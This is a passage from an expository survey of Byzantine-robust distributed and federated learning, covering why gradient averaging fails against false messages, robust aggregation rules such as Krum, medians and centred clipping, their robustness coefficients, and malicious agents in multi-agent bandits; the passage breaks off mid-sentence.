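# Byzantine-robust distributed learning: learning with participants who may be honest or adversarial

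## Learning together when some participants may lie

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies groups of machines or agents that learn together when some of them may send false information and nobody knows which. The false information may come from an attacker, a broken machine or corrupt data. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a primer on the field, covers all of these in one definition, which includes nodes with corrupt data and machines that "can misbehave arbitrarily". The discussion below covers two settings, one in which many workers train a single model for a server and another in which many agents each face the same repeated choice and share advice about the best option.

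### Training one model on many machines

A model here is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its answer to any input. A loss function measures how wrong those answers are on a set of examples, and training searches for parameters that make the loss low. The search uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises most steeply, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. Computing the gradient over all the data requires a lot of computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample, takes a step, and repeats with a new sample.

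Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual way of spreading this work over many machines. A parameter server holds the model and proceeds in synchronous rounds. In each round it sends the current parameters x to N workers. Every worker draws a sample from its share of the data, estimates the gradient at x and returns the estimate. The server averages the N estimates and takes a step against the average:

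new x = x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ to g_N are the workers' estimates and γ is a small number, the step size.

Averaging also reduces error. If the estimates are independent and each is right on average, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the mean is one N-th of the variance of a single estimate. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) note in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* that for convex cost functions (roughly, bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also the lowest point), ordinary SGD comes within ε of the lowest cost in a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ε²N), so doubling the machines halves the rounds. This holds only while every machine works correctly, and each added machine is another that can crash or miscompute. Blanchard and colleagues cite a report that Google was already using 16,000 processors to train one image classifier in 2012.

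### When the data stay with their owners

In a data centre, the operator can shuffle one dataset and divide it evenly among machines. Federated learning doesn't allow this, because each client, such as a phone, keeps its own data and sends the server only an update to the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and was written with phones in mind, since people type passwords and private messages on them.

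Communication is the bottleneck in this setting. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and expected phones to take part only while charged, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. They therefore had each client do more computation per message. The server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each client runs several gradient steps on its own data and returns the updated model. The server then averages these models, giving more weight to clients with more examples. If each client takes a single step on all its data, the result is identical to averaging gradients. With many local steps, training in their experiments took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised SGD.

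Averaging whole models doesn't always work. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, the averaged model performed badly. When both networks started from the same point and trained on different data, the average performed better than either network. Federated averaging also uses a shared starting point, since all clients begin each round with the same model.

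Federated learning makes it harder to guard against false messages for two reasons. First, clients hold different data, such as what each person types, so even honest clients can send quite different updates. The literature calls this heterogeneity. Second, the server cannot see the data behind an update. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review written at Google, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) concede that verifying work done on clients can be difficult, and some of the privacy techniques they describe make it more so. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, lets the server see the sum of many clients' updates but no individual update, which protects the clients but also hides unusual updates that might need inspection. Some researchers therefore treat robustness and privacy as one problem, as in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker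 Assumptions* (2026). McMahan and colleagues had left the problem open from the start, listing clients that send corrupted updates among the practical issues beyond their scope.

Federated systems have since become widely used. Google trains next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri, while groups of hospitals have done the same with medical records and banks with fraud detection. However, the data no longer always stay with the clients. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a new Google production system in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Secure server hardware, which can prove to outsiders what program it is running, then computes the gradients. Clients of such a system can't falsify gradients because they don't compute them, but encryption alone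 does not stop them from uploading false examples.

### Why the average fails

Suppose a server trains a model with a single parameter by averaging gradient estimates from five workers. Four workers are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The fifth sends −16, which changes the average to (4.0 − 16)/5 = −2.4. The server therefore raises the parameter when it should lower it, and the step is 2.4 times as large as it should be.

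The fifth worker could just as easily have made the mean any other value U by sending 5U − 4.0. Sending −4 makes the mean zero, which stops training, and sending 31 makes it 7. Adding honest workers would not help, since even with a thousand of them the liar could still set the mean by sending a larger number.

Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement, for gradients of any length and for any weighted sum in which each worker's weight is not zero. If the weights are λ₁ to λ_N and worker N is the liar, it sends

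(U − λ₁g₁ − … − λ_{N−1}g_{N−1}) / λ_N

and the sum comes out at exactly U. No clever choice of fixed weights escapes this. The server could set λ_N to zero, but, as they point out, it would first have to find out which worker is the Byzantine one.

In this example, the server could easily spot −16 and discard it, or simply use the median of the five messages, which is 1.0. Lies are harder to detect in real gradients, which can have millions of entries, and honest estimates vary because each worker saw a different sample. The liar can also send a less extreme value. If it sends 0.7, the mean drops only to 0.94, and an honest worker could easily have sent 0.7 by chance. If the liar does this every round, the errors can add up.

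### What a Byzantine participant may do

Of the N participants, f are Byzantine and H = N − f are honest. An honest participant follows the prescribed procedure, although its messages may look unusual because of its data or chance. A Byzantine participant may send anything.

The usual threat model assumes a powerful adversary. Blanchard and colleagues let Byzantine workers know the whole system, including the server's rule for combining messages and the vectors that other workers propose. The formula for the liar's message above relies on this knowledge, because making the average exactly equal to U requires knowing the sum of everyone else's gradients. A worker without that knowledge can still ruin the average by sending a huge number, but it can't control the exact result. Byzantine participants may also collude. For example, one may send a message only to make another's look reasonable.

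Adversarial participants don't have to misbehave all the time. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) counts faults round by round, with up to f of the N workers faulty in any given round. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) allow for agents that give good advice until others trust them and then abuse that trust. Under this model, a clean record is therefore weak evidence of honesty, which is a problem for any defence that relies on records.

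The model limits the number of adversarial participants, f. Many defences take f, or an upper limit on it, as an input, but they are never told which participants are adversarial. Without some limit no guarantee would be possible, because a large enough group of liars could behave exactly as if they were training honestly on different data, and the server could not tell which group was honest. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the server is reliable and that messages arrive in synchronized rounds, with a missing message counted as zero.

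The argument for assuming the worst case is that a guarantee against the worst behaviour also covers every milder kind, so nobody has to list the kinds beforehand. In practice, few attackers can read every message in a system, and many "Byzantine" workers are machines with a stalled process or a skewed sample of the data. Vial and colleagues admit that "malicious" is something of a misnomer for a faulty machine, but keep the word to stress that they plan for the worst case. A defence built against an all-knowing opponent may be more cautious than an ordinary breakdown requires.

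The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the problem, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors who can do anything. Lamport first made the generals Albanian, but changed their nationality after someone pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might be offended.

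The generals must agree on a plan and keep a few traitors from making it a bad one. A trusted server solves the first problem by sending the same model to every participant, but the second remains. Statisticians worked on versions of the second problem for decades before machine learning researchers took it up, as *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) recounts.

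### Learning by choosing

The second form of learning starts from the multi-armed bandit problem. Suppose someone new to a town eats out every evening at one of K restaurants. Each restaurant is an arm with an average quality, say the chance of a good meal, which the diner does not know. Each visit gives one noisy sample of the restaurant visited and no information about the others. If three restaurants have chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the first is the best arm, and the arm gaps Δ of the other two are 0.2 and 0.3. Regret is the expected reward lost over T choices by not always choosing the best arm, so each evening adds the gap of the restaurant chosen. A diner who spends 70, 20 and 10 evenings at the three restaurants has a regret of 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 = 7 good meals. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes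 the difficulty as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and exploring others that might give higher ones.

Vial and colleagues study many such diners choosing among the same restaurants. The diners keep their own tallies and occasionally ask each other for recommendations. Honest diners name the restaurant they think is best, while a Byzantine diner, which papers on bandits usually call a malicious agent, can name any restaurant. Good recommendations spread, so each diner can try only a few restaurants. But a diner who trusts every recommendation can end up trying all the bad ones, and Vial and colleagues prove that a single malicious agent can cancel the benefit of cooperation in the best earlier algorithm of this kind.

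### Limiting influence, or learning whom to ignore

There are two broad aims when some participants may lie. One is to limit what any of them can do. The server replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far f arbitrary messages can move the result, without having to decide who lied. In the five-worker example, the median stays at 1.0 whether the fifth worker sends −16 or −16 million. Such a rule works from the first round and gives no credit for past good behaviour, so a liar gains nothing by acting honestly at first. But the liar remains a participant and can use whatever small influence the rule leaves it again in the next round.

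The other aim is to learn which participants to ignore, which requires memory and some way to judge past messages. In bandit problems, there is a natural way to do this: an agent that receives a restaurant recommendation can eat there and block the adviser for a while if the food is poor. A gradient is harder to judge. The server can compare it with the other workers' messages, but may have little else to go on unless it keeps some data of its own or has the work done twice. Successfully excluding a dishonest worker helps more than any limit on its influence can, because once the fifth worker is gone, the server can return to a plain average of the other four and get the full cancellation of their errors.

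Vial and colleagues find that honest agents also mistakenly block one another early on, when a few unlucky samples make a good arm look bad or a bad one look good. If those blocks lasted too long, they could keep recommendations of the best arm from spreading.

Honest participants with unusual data are a problem for both approaches. Suppose the fifth worker is honest after all and sends 3.0 because its users differ from the rest. The correct average is then 1.4, but the median is 1.0, and so is the average if the server drops the fifth worker.

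## Aggregation rules that limit any one participant's influence

Rules that limit a liar's influence are called robust aggregation rules, and the simplest is the median from the five-worker example. Some sort the workers' values for each parameter separately, while others compare whole messages by the distances between them.

### Sorting the values for each parameter

A gradient has one entry, or coordinate, for each of the model's d parameters. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the N participants' values in each coordinate. For example, the median of the messages −16, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 is 1.0. As long as fewer than half the participants are Byzantine, each coordinate's median stays within the range of the honest values.

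The coordinate-wise trimmed mean deletes the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the N − 2f that remain. With f = 1, the server deletes −16 and 1.1 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives 0.97. This removes the false value, −16, but also an honest one, 1.1. The rule always deletes at least f honest values, because it deletes 2f in total and at most f are false. It still averages several values, so some of their noise cancels.

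A false value can survive trimming only if it falls within the range of the honest values. Suppose q false values survive. Then at most f − q of the f largest values, which are deleted, are false, so at least q of them are honest. The same is true of the f smallest values. Each surviving false value can therefore be matched with a deleted honest value at least as far from the honest average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, base their proof for the trimmed mean on this matching.

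Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce a vector that reflects none of the workers' updates. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), while the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A parameter that matters to only one worker in three, such as one for a rare word, would never change under the median.

### Measuring distances between whole messages

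The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all N messages. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, so it also gives 1.0 on the five messages. For the three vectors above, it gives one third in each coordinate, the same as the average.

The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the messages, so a message pulls harder the farther away it is. Minimising the sum of unsquared distances instead gives every message the same pull at any distance.

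Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the messages it received. They first considered picking the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which works against one liar but not against two. Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one liar sends −29 and an accomplice sends −4. The first liar's message is too extreme to be picked, but it brings the average of all seven messages to exactly −4. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the messages, so the server picks the accomplice's message.

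Krum avoids this by ignoring distant messages. For each message, the server finds the N − f − 2 nearest others and adds up the squared distances to them. The message with the lowest score wins. In the original example, with N = 5 and f = 1, each message has two neighbours:

- Each 1.0 scores 0.01, because the other 1.0 is at distance zero and the next nearest message is 0.1 away.
- 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each.
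- −16 scores about 575.

Krum returns 1.0. In the example with the accomplice, each message has three neighbours, so −4 scores about 74, and Krum instead chooses an honest message with a lower score of 0.01. Krum is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.

The proof depends on the number of neighbours used in the score. Every message has f + 1 others outside its neighbourhood, and at most f of those can be false. So for an honest message, at least one honest message lies farther away than all its neighbours, and its score is therefore limited by the distances between honest messages. Krum can select a false message only if its score is no higher than the honest messages' scores. At least N − 2f − 2 of the false message's neighbours are honest, so it must be close to them. This number must be positive, which is why Krum requires N > 2f + 2.

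Krum wastes a lot of work, since the server uses one gradient and discards the other N − 1. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum m times, removing the winner each time, and averaging the m winners. They also mentioned a variant, now called MultiKrum, that requires less computation. In MultiKrum, the server computes the scores once and averages the m messages with the lowest scores. They did not prove that this variant is robust.

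With m = 4, MultiKrum drops −16 from the five messages and returns exactly 1.0, the honest average. A liar has more influence if it sends 0.95. Its score is then 0.005, lower than 0.0125 for the honest 0.9 and 0.02 for the honest 1.1, so MultiKrum keeps the lie, drops the honest 1.1 and returns 0.9625, which is a small error.

### A common measure of robustness

To compare these rules, Allouah and colleagues define a robustness coefficient, κ. Take any N messages and any subset S containing H of them. A rule F has coefficient κ if its output always satisfies

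‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/H) · Σ_{i in S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

Here x̄_S is the average of the messages in S, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the squared error of the rule if the members of S are the honest ones. The right side is κ times the average squared distance of their messages from x̄_S, so a smaller κ gives a tighter bound on the error.

Of the five messages, the four honest ones average 1.0, with an average squared deviation of 0.005. The trimmed mean differs from that average by 0.033, so its squared error is 0.0011, or 0.22 times the average squared deviation. The median equals the average exactly. The definition also covers subsets that include −16, because the server can't tell which four messages are honest. The messages −16, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 average −3.3, with an average squared deviation of 54. If these four were the honest ones, the median's squared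 error would be 18.3, or 0.34 times the average squared deviation. The definition allows this large error because honest messages so far apart would give the server little information.

Allouah and colleagues analyse gradient descent in which honest workers compute exact gradients on all their data and the server combines the gradients it receives using a rule with coefficient κ. After T rounds, at the best model the server has found, the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where G² is an upper limit on the average squared deviation of the honest gradients. Halving κ therefore halves the limit on the error that remains however long training runs. If all honest workers hold the same data, G is zero, and this limit approaches zero as training continues under any rule with a finite κ.

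### Why κ cannot reach zero

Suppose that 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, send 16 zeros and 4 ones. The Byzantine workers may have sent all four ones. In that case the honest messages are all zero and their deviation is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly 0.

The four liars may instead be among the workers who sent zero. Then the honest workers sent 12 zeros and 4 ones, which average 0.25 and have an average squared deviation of 0.1875. The server receives the same 20 numbers, so it must return the same answer, 0. Its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is one third of the average squared deviation, so κ is at least 1/3.

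The same calculation with f ones and H zeros gives the general lower bound:

κ ≥ f / (H − f)

More computation cannot improve this bound, because the two situations produce identical messages. The bound is 0.125 when 10% of the workers are Byzantine, 2 when 40% are, and 24.5 when 49% are. If half are Byzantine and the workers send 10 zeros and 10 ones, either group could be the honest one, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1. One half is therefore the breakdown point, the Byzantine fraction at or above which no useful guarantee is possible.

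### What each rule guarantees

The proof for the geometric median is short. Let D be its distance from the honest average, and let r_i be honest worker i's distance from that average. Moving from the honest average to the geometric median lengthens the distance to each honest message by at least D − 2r_i and shortens the distance to each false one by at most D. The geometric median minimises the total distance, so this move cannot increase it. Therefore H·D − 2Σr_i − f·D ≤ 0, and D is at most 2H/(H − f) times the average r_i. Squaring gives κ = 4H²/(H − f)².

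Allouah and colleagues prove similar limits for the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the same formulas. Both papers use "Krum" for a variant that counts one more neighbour than the original rule, so the figure of 8 for N = 20 and f = 4 strictly applies only to that variant. The table below adds newer limits from *Byzantine Machine Learning*, the 2026 paper that gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

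| Rule | Proven upper limit on κ | N = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6Hf/(H − f)² | 2.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4H²/(H − f)² | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4H²/(H − f)² | 7.1 |
| Krum, 2023 proof | 6H/(H − f) | 8.0 |
| Krum, 2026 proof | (√2 + 1)²H/(H − f) | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum with m = H | (√(H − f) + √(2f) + f/√H)²/(H − f) | 4.4 |
| Lower bound for every rule | f/(H − f) | 0.33 |

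The differences are larger when liars are rare. With one liar among 100 workers, the lower bound is 0.01. The trimmed mean's limit falls to 0.06, because the rule deletes only two values per coordinate and averages the rest. The limits for Krum and both medians stay above 4, because these rules don't become the plain average as f approaches zero. Allouah and colleagues close most of this gap by averaging each message with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule.

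These figures are upper limits on the worst case, so a rule may be better than its entry in the table. *Byzantine Machine Learning* defines κ* as the smallest valid coefficient for a given rule and gives upper and lower limits on it. Allouah and colleagues had called their analysis tight, but the newer paper shows that it was not tight for Krum. In this example, the newer paper lowers Krum's upper limit slightly, from 8.0 to 7.8, and raises its lower limit much more, from 0.33 to 1.29.

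The higher figure comes from a simple case with 20 workers. Nine send 1 and eleven send 0, and four of those who send 0 are liars. The honest workers are split nine to seven in favour of 1, with an average of 0.56. With the liars included, a message of 0 has more close neighbours than a message of 1, so Krum returns 0. Because Krum must pick a single message, four liars are enough to decide whether it returns 0 or 1.

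For MultiKrum, the worst case the paper found uses the same trick as the liar's 0.95. Four honest workers send −1, twelve send 0, and four liars send a number just below 1. The lies are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so MultiKrum keeps the lies and drops the −1s. It returns almost 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is almost 0.25 and the average squared deviation is 0.1875, so their ratio shows that κ* is at least 1.33.

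With 20 workers, 4 of them adversarial, κ* lies between 1.29 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.33 and 4.4 for MultiKrum. The ranges overlap, so the theory does not yet show that MultiKrum is more robust, although practitioners prefer it and the paper cites several experiments in which it did better. MultiKrum's upper limit is lower than Krum's only when it averages at least ten of the 20 messages. The limit is also not always tight. When f = 0 and m = N, MultiKrum is the average and makes no error, but the formula still gives 1. The paper leaves tight coefficients for the trimmed mean and the two medians as an open problem.

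A ranking by proven limits can also mislead in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, whose data differed greatly. They tried five attacks on each rule. The lowest accuracy across the attacks was 58% for the geometric median, 27% for the trimmed mean, 19% for the coordinate-wise median and 10% for Krum, which is no better than guessing. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98%. The trimmed mean has the best proven limit of the four but was far less accurate than the geometric median. The two medians have the same proven limit, yet their accuracies differed by almost 40 points. The coefficient bounds the damage from the worst possible messages, and a particular attack on a particular network may do much less.

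### Computing cost

The server has to run the rule in every round, and the number of model parameters, d, can be in the billions. With N participants, the coordinate-wise median takes time proportional to dN, and the trimmed mean, which requires sorting, takes time proportional to dN·log N. The geometric median has no general formula, so the server approximates it iteratively. Allouah and colleagues report that an approximation with tolerance ε takes time proportional to dN + d/ε².

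Krum and MultiKrum compare every pair of messages across all d coordinates, which takes time proportional to dN². With 20 workers they make 190 comparisons, and with 1,000 workers almost 500,000. Blanchard and colleagues borrowed part of the idea from a method that needs far more computation, in which the server examines every possible group of N − f messages and picks the most compact one. There are 4,845 such groups for N = 20 and f = 4, and about 5 × 10²⁰ for N = 100 and f = 20.

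For every rule in the table, computing time grows only in proportion to d. Some older algorithms for reaching agreement on a vector need time on the order of N^d, which Blanchard and colleagues consider reasonable for robots meeting in two or three dimensions but not for machine learning.

### The effect of many dimensions

A coordinate-wise rule has the same κ in any dimension d. A squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, so if the inequality holds in every coordinate, summing over the coordinates shows that it holds for the whole vector. Earlier analyses of the median and the trimmed mean gave coefficients that grew with d, and Allouah and colleagues removed that dependence.

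However, the honest messages differ from one another. If each of the d coordinates has noise of standard deviation σ, an honest gradient typically lies √d·σ away from the true one. With a million parameters and σ = 0.01, that distance is 10, and two honest gradients are about 14.1 apart.

Suppose an adversarial participant sends the honest average with 9 added to one coordinate. That is 900 times the ordinary noise in that coordinate, but Krum will choose the message because it is only about 13.5 away from each honest message, closer than the honest messages are to one another. The squared error is 81 and the honest deviation is 100, so the result is well within Krum's guarantee, which limits the total error but not how it is spread across coordinates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* credits a 2018 paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with identifying weaknesses in distance-based rules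 and proposing the rule Bulyan in response.

This lie would barely change the coordinate-wise median, which ignores how large an extreme value is. But a group of liars can push every coordinate in a chosen direction by a fraction of its noise. Across a million coordinates, these shifts add up to a vector whose length is comparable to √d·σ, where d is the number of coordinates and σ is the noise in each. The damage grows if the group repeats the shifts every round.

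In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) apply a stricter test, which counts corrupt values in each coordinate instead of counting corrupt messages. Different workers' messages can then be corrupt in different coordinates, so there may be no entirely clean message. They prove that both Krum and the mean fail this test. Krum returns a whole message, so if every message contains a corrupt value, its output does too.

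Dimension also enters Krum's original guarantee, which Blanchard and colleagues stated without κ. They required the rule's expected output to point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient g, at an angle of less than 90 degrees. They proved this on the condition that

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where η depends only on N and f. For N = 20 and f = 4 it is about 9.5, so the gradient has to be 9.5 times as long as the typical noise. Workers can reduce the noise by using more examples per estimate, but it falls only with the square root of their number, and a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many examples. Noise added to protect privacy would make the condition harder to meet. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) lists a condition of this kind for each rule in its experiments.

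As training nears a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the noise generally does not, so the condition eventually fails and liars can use the noise to bias Krum's choice. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, point out that the proof assumes honest gradients are independent, identically distributed and right on average, which rules out workers with different data, and that it shows where training ends up but not how many rounds that takes. They also note that such constants are hard to estimate in practice because they depend on the length of the true gradient, which is unknown. A bound on κ needs none of these assumptions, since it holds for any set of messages in any round.

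### Guessing the number of liars wrongly

The trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum all need the number of adversarial participants, f, as an input, and the operator of a real server has to guess it. Chen and colleagues study what happens when the guess, f̂, differs from f.

If the guess is too low, the guarantee can disappear completely. Suppose the server deletes one value at each end, but two of the five workers lie and send −16. The honest workers send 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The server deletes one −16 and the 1.1, and averages −16, 1.0 and 1.0 to get −4.7. The liars can move the result as far as they like by sending more extreme numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that with such a rule, training on some learning problems diverges from any starting point and with any constant step size.

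If the guess is too high, the rule still works but is less accurate than it could be. Chen and colleagues show that a rule built to withstand f̂ liars, when there are really f, has a coefficient of at least

f̂ / (N − f − f̂)

As before, a rule built for f̂ liars must ignore any f̂ dissenters when everyone else agrees, even if the dissenters are honest. With 20 workers and 4 liars, the lower bound on error is 0.33 if the rule is built for 4 liars and 1.29 if it is built for 9. With no liars, a rule built for 9 still has a lower bound of 0.82, whereas plain averaging would make no error. Chen and colleagues also construct a rule whose error they prove is within a constant factor of the bound, though that factor is 84.

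To see the effect in practice, they used the trimmed mean to train an image classifier with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In some runs, 4 clients were Byzantine and sent random noise. The table shows the percentage of images the classifier labeled correctly.

| Guess f̂ | 4 liars, similar data | 4 liars, very different data | No liars, similar data | No liars, very different data |
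|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 11.5 | 78.3 | 51.9 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 48.5 |
| 7 | 74.0 | 43.7 | 77.9 | 43.4 |

When clients had similar data, guessing one liar too few lost 50 points, while guessing three too many lost less than 2, so a cautious server would do well to guess high. Guessing high did more harm when their data were very different. Preparing for seven liars when there were none lost 22 points, because the server then deletes 14 of the 16 values in each coordinate, all from honest clients. Random noise is also a crude attack, and liars who matched the spread of the honest clients' values could do more damage at any setting.

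The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median don't require the server to guess the number of liars, because neither has f in its definition. Their limits on κ hold for any number of liars below half the participants. Their disadvantage appears when there are few liars or none, because a median differs from the average even when everyone is honest.

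## Small repeated biases and the use of past messages

The coefficient κ limits an aggregation rule's error in a single round, but the error can point in the same direction in every round. A rule that guards against outliers will not remove a false message that lies within the spread of the honest messages.

Suppose the rule's output for one parameter has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and liars add a bias of 0.05. In one round the bias is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, and nobody could detect it. Over many rounds the noise partly cancels, but the bias adds up. After 16 rounds the bias has shifted the sum of the outputs by 0.8, which is as much as the noise typically has. After 1,600 rounds the bias has shifted it by 80 and the noise by about 8.

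In training, a repeated bias moves the model until the true gradient exactly offsets the bias, and the model then stays there. If the loss is μx²/2, its gradient is μx, so a bias b holds the model at a distance b/μ from the minimum, where the loss is b²/(2μ) above its minimum value. This excess is greatest when μ is small, meaning the loss is nearly flat.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) and *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) showed that attackers can exploit small repeated biases by keeping false messages within the noise of the honest ones and coordinating them across rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) repeated the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on an image classifier, which lost a lot of accuracy under every robust rule tested.

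A rule can also produce a repeated bias when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of skewed gradient noise with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. A server that uses the median underestimates the mean by about 0.24 in every round, however many workers it has. They also trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. With 16 honest workers, each using one image per message, Krum and both medians reached only 75% accuracy, the share of images that showed the two most common digits. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

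### Why the server has to track its workers

The rules described so far use only the current round's messages, so the result would be the same if the workers swapped names between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no method with this property can be sure of reaching the minimum. On some problems its expected excess loss is at least proportional to

(f/N) · σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient. More rounds do not reduce this error.

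The proof compares two situations. In the first, every worker is honest, and in each round a few of them happen to draw unusual examples, which pull the average gradient in one direction. In the second, honest workers never draw such examples, and liars send the same unusual values instead. The correct models differ, but the server receives the same collection of numbers in both situations. It could tell them apart only by looking at who sent the unusual values, which come from different workers each round in the first situation and always from the same few in the second.

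The theorem applies only when there are at least 4(1 + ln T) Byzantine workers for T rounds, which is 32 for 1,000 rounds. The remedy works only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If a different group can be Byzantine in each round, as some threat models allow, tracking workers doesn't help and the limit applies to every method. The same problem arises when participants can rejoin under new names, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering everyone in advance.

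### Momentum

Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

new m = β · old m + (1 − β) · g

Here g is the new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9. The server then applies a robust rule to the workers' momentum vectors.

An honest worker's noise is independent from round to round, so it partly cancels in the average. The latest gradient has weight 1 − β, the one before it β(1 − β), and so on. Adding up the squares of these weights gives the variance of m as a fraction of the variance of g:

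(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β)

For β = 0.9, the variance falls to 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, of its former value, and the standard deviation falls to about 23%. For β = 0.99, the figures are 0.5% and 7%.

Averaging past messages does not shrink a constant bias, because the average of a constant is the same constant. If honest noise has a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 0.5 is half a standard deviation and easy to hide. Averaging with β = 0.9 reduces the noise, so the same bias becomes 2.2 standard deviations. A liar can ignore the formula and send anything, but to stay within the honest spread it must now keep its bias to about a quarter of the previous size.

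The disadvantage is that momentum includes gradients computed at earlier models, which may no longer be accurate. The model must therefore move slowly enough for old gradients to remain useful, and the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues ties the two together, with smaller steps allowing a β closer to 1. For a suitable robust rule, they show that the average squared gradient over T rounds is roughly proportional to

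√( σ²/T · (1/N + f/N) )

This tends to zero as T grows, which a method that doesn't track workers cannot guarantee. However, liars make training much slower. With 100 workers, the sum in brackets rises from 0.01 with no liars to 0.11 with 10, so the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. Adding workers does not help much if the proportion of liars stays the same, since only the first term shrinks.

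### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new aggregation rule, centred clipping, which uses the previous round's result as a reference point v. In each round the server

1. subtracts v from each worker's message,
2. shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ, keeping its direction,
3. averages the N differences and adds the average to v.

If the five messages are −16, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with v = 0.9 and τ = 0.2, their differences from v are −16.9, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The server shortens the first difference to −0.2, averages the five to get 0.04, and adds this to v, giving 0.94. No worker can move the result by more than τ/N, or 0.04 here. Repeating the three steps on the same messages makes the result converge to 0.95, while the honest average is 1.0.

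A single pass is often enough in practice, since the previous result is usually a good starting point. Each pass takes time proportional to dN, compared with dN² for Krum. If τ is too small, the server also shortens honest participants' differences from the previous result, and the new result lags behind. If τ is too large, adversarial participants gain influence. In the paper's tests, accuracy was stable for values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000.

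The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. It covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and it limits the squared error to 4,000 times f/N times the typical squared distance between two honest messages, plus a term for a poor starting point. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve the constants. Xu and colleagues list centred clipping among the rules with no finite κ. A rule with a finite κ must return the exact answer whenever all honest messages agree, but in the example, the liar could still hold the result at 0.95 if all four honest workers had sent 1.0.

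To test both ideas, Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were Byzantine in most runs, and 11 in runs using the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all the experiments. Against the two 2019 attacks, it came very close to plain averaging with no attackers. They ran some experiments only twice, so small differences between rules may be due to chance.

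### How much error remains

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse training with any rule that has a finite κ, with and without momentum. They bound the expected squared length of the honest workers' average gradient, averaged over T rounds. Leaving out constant factors, the bound without momentum is

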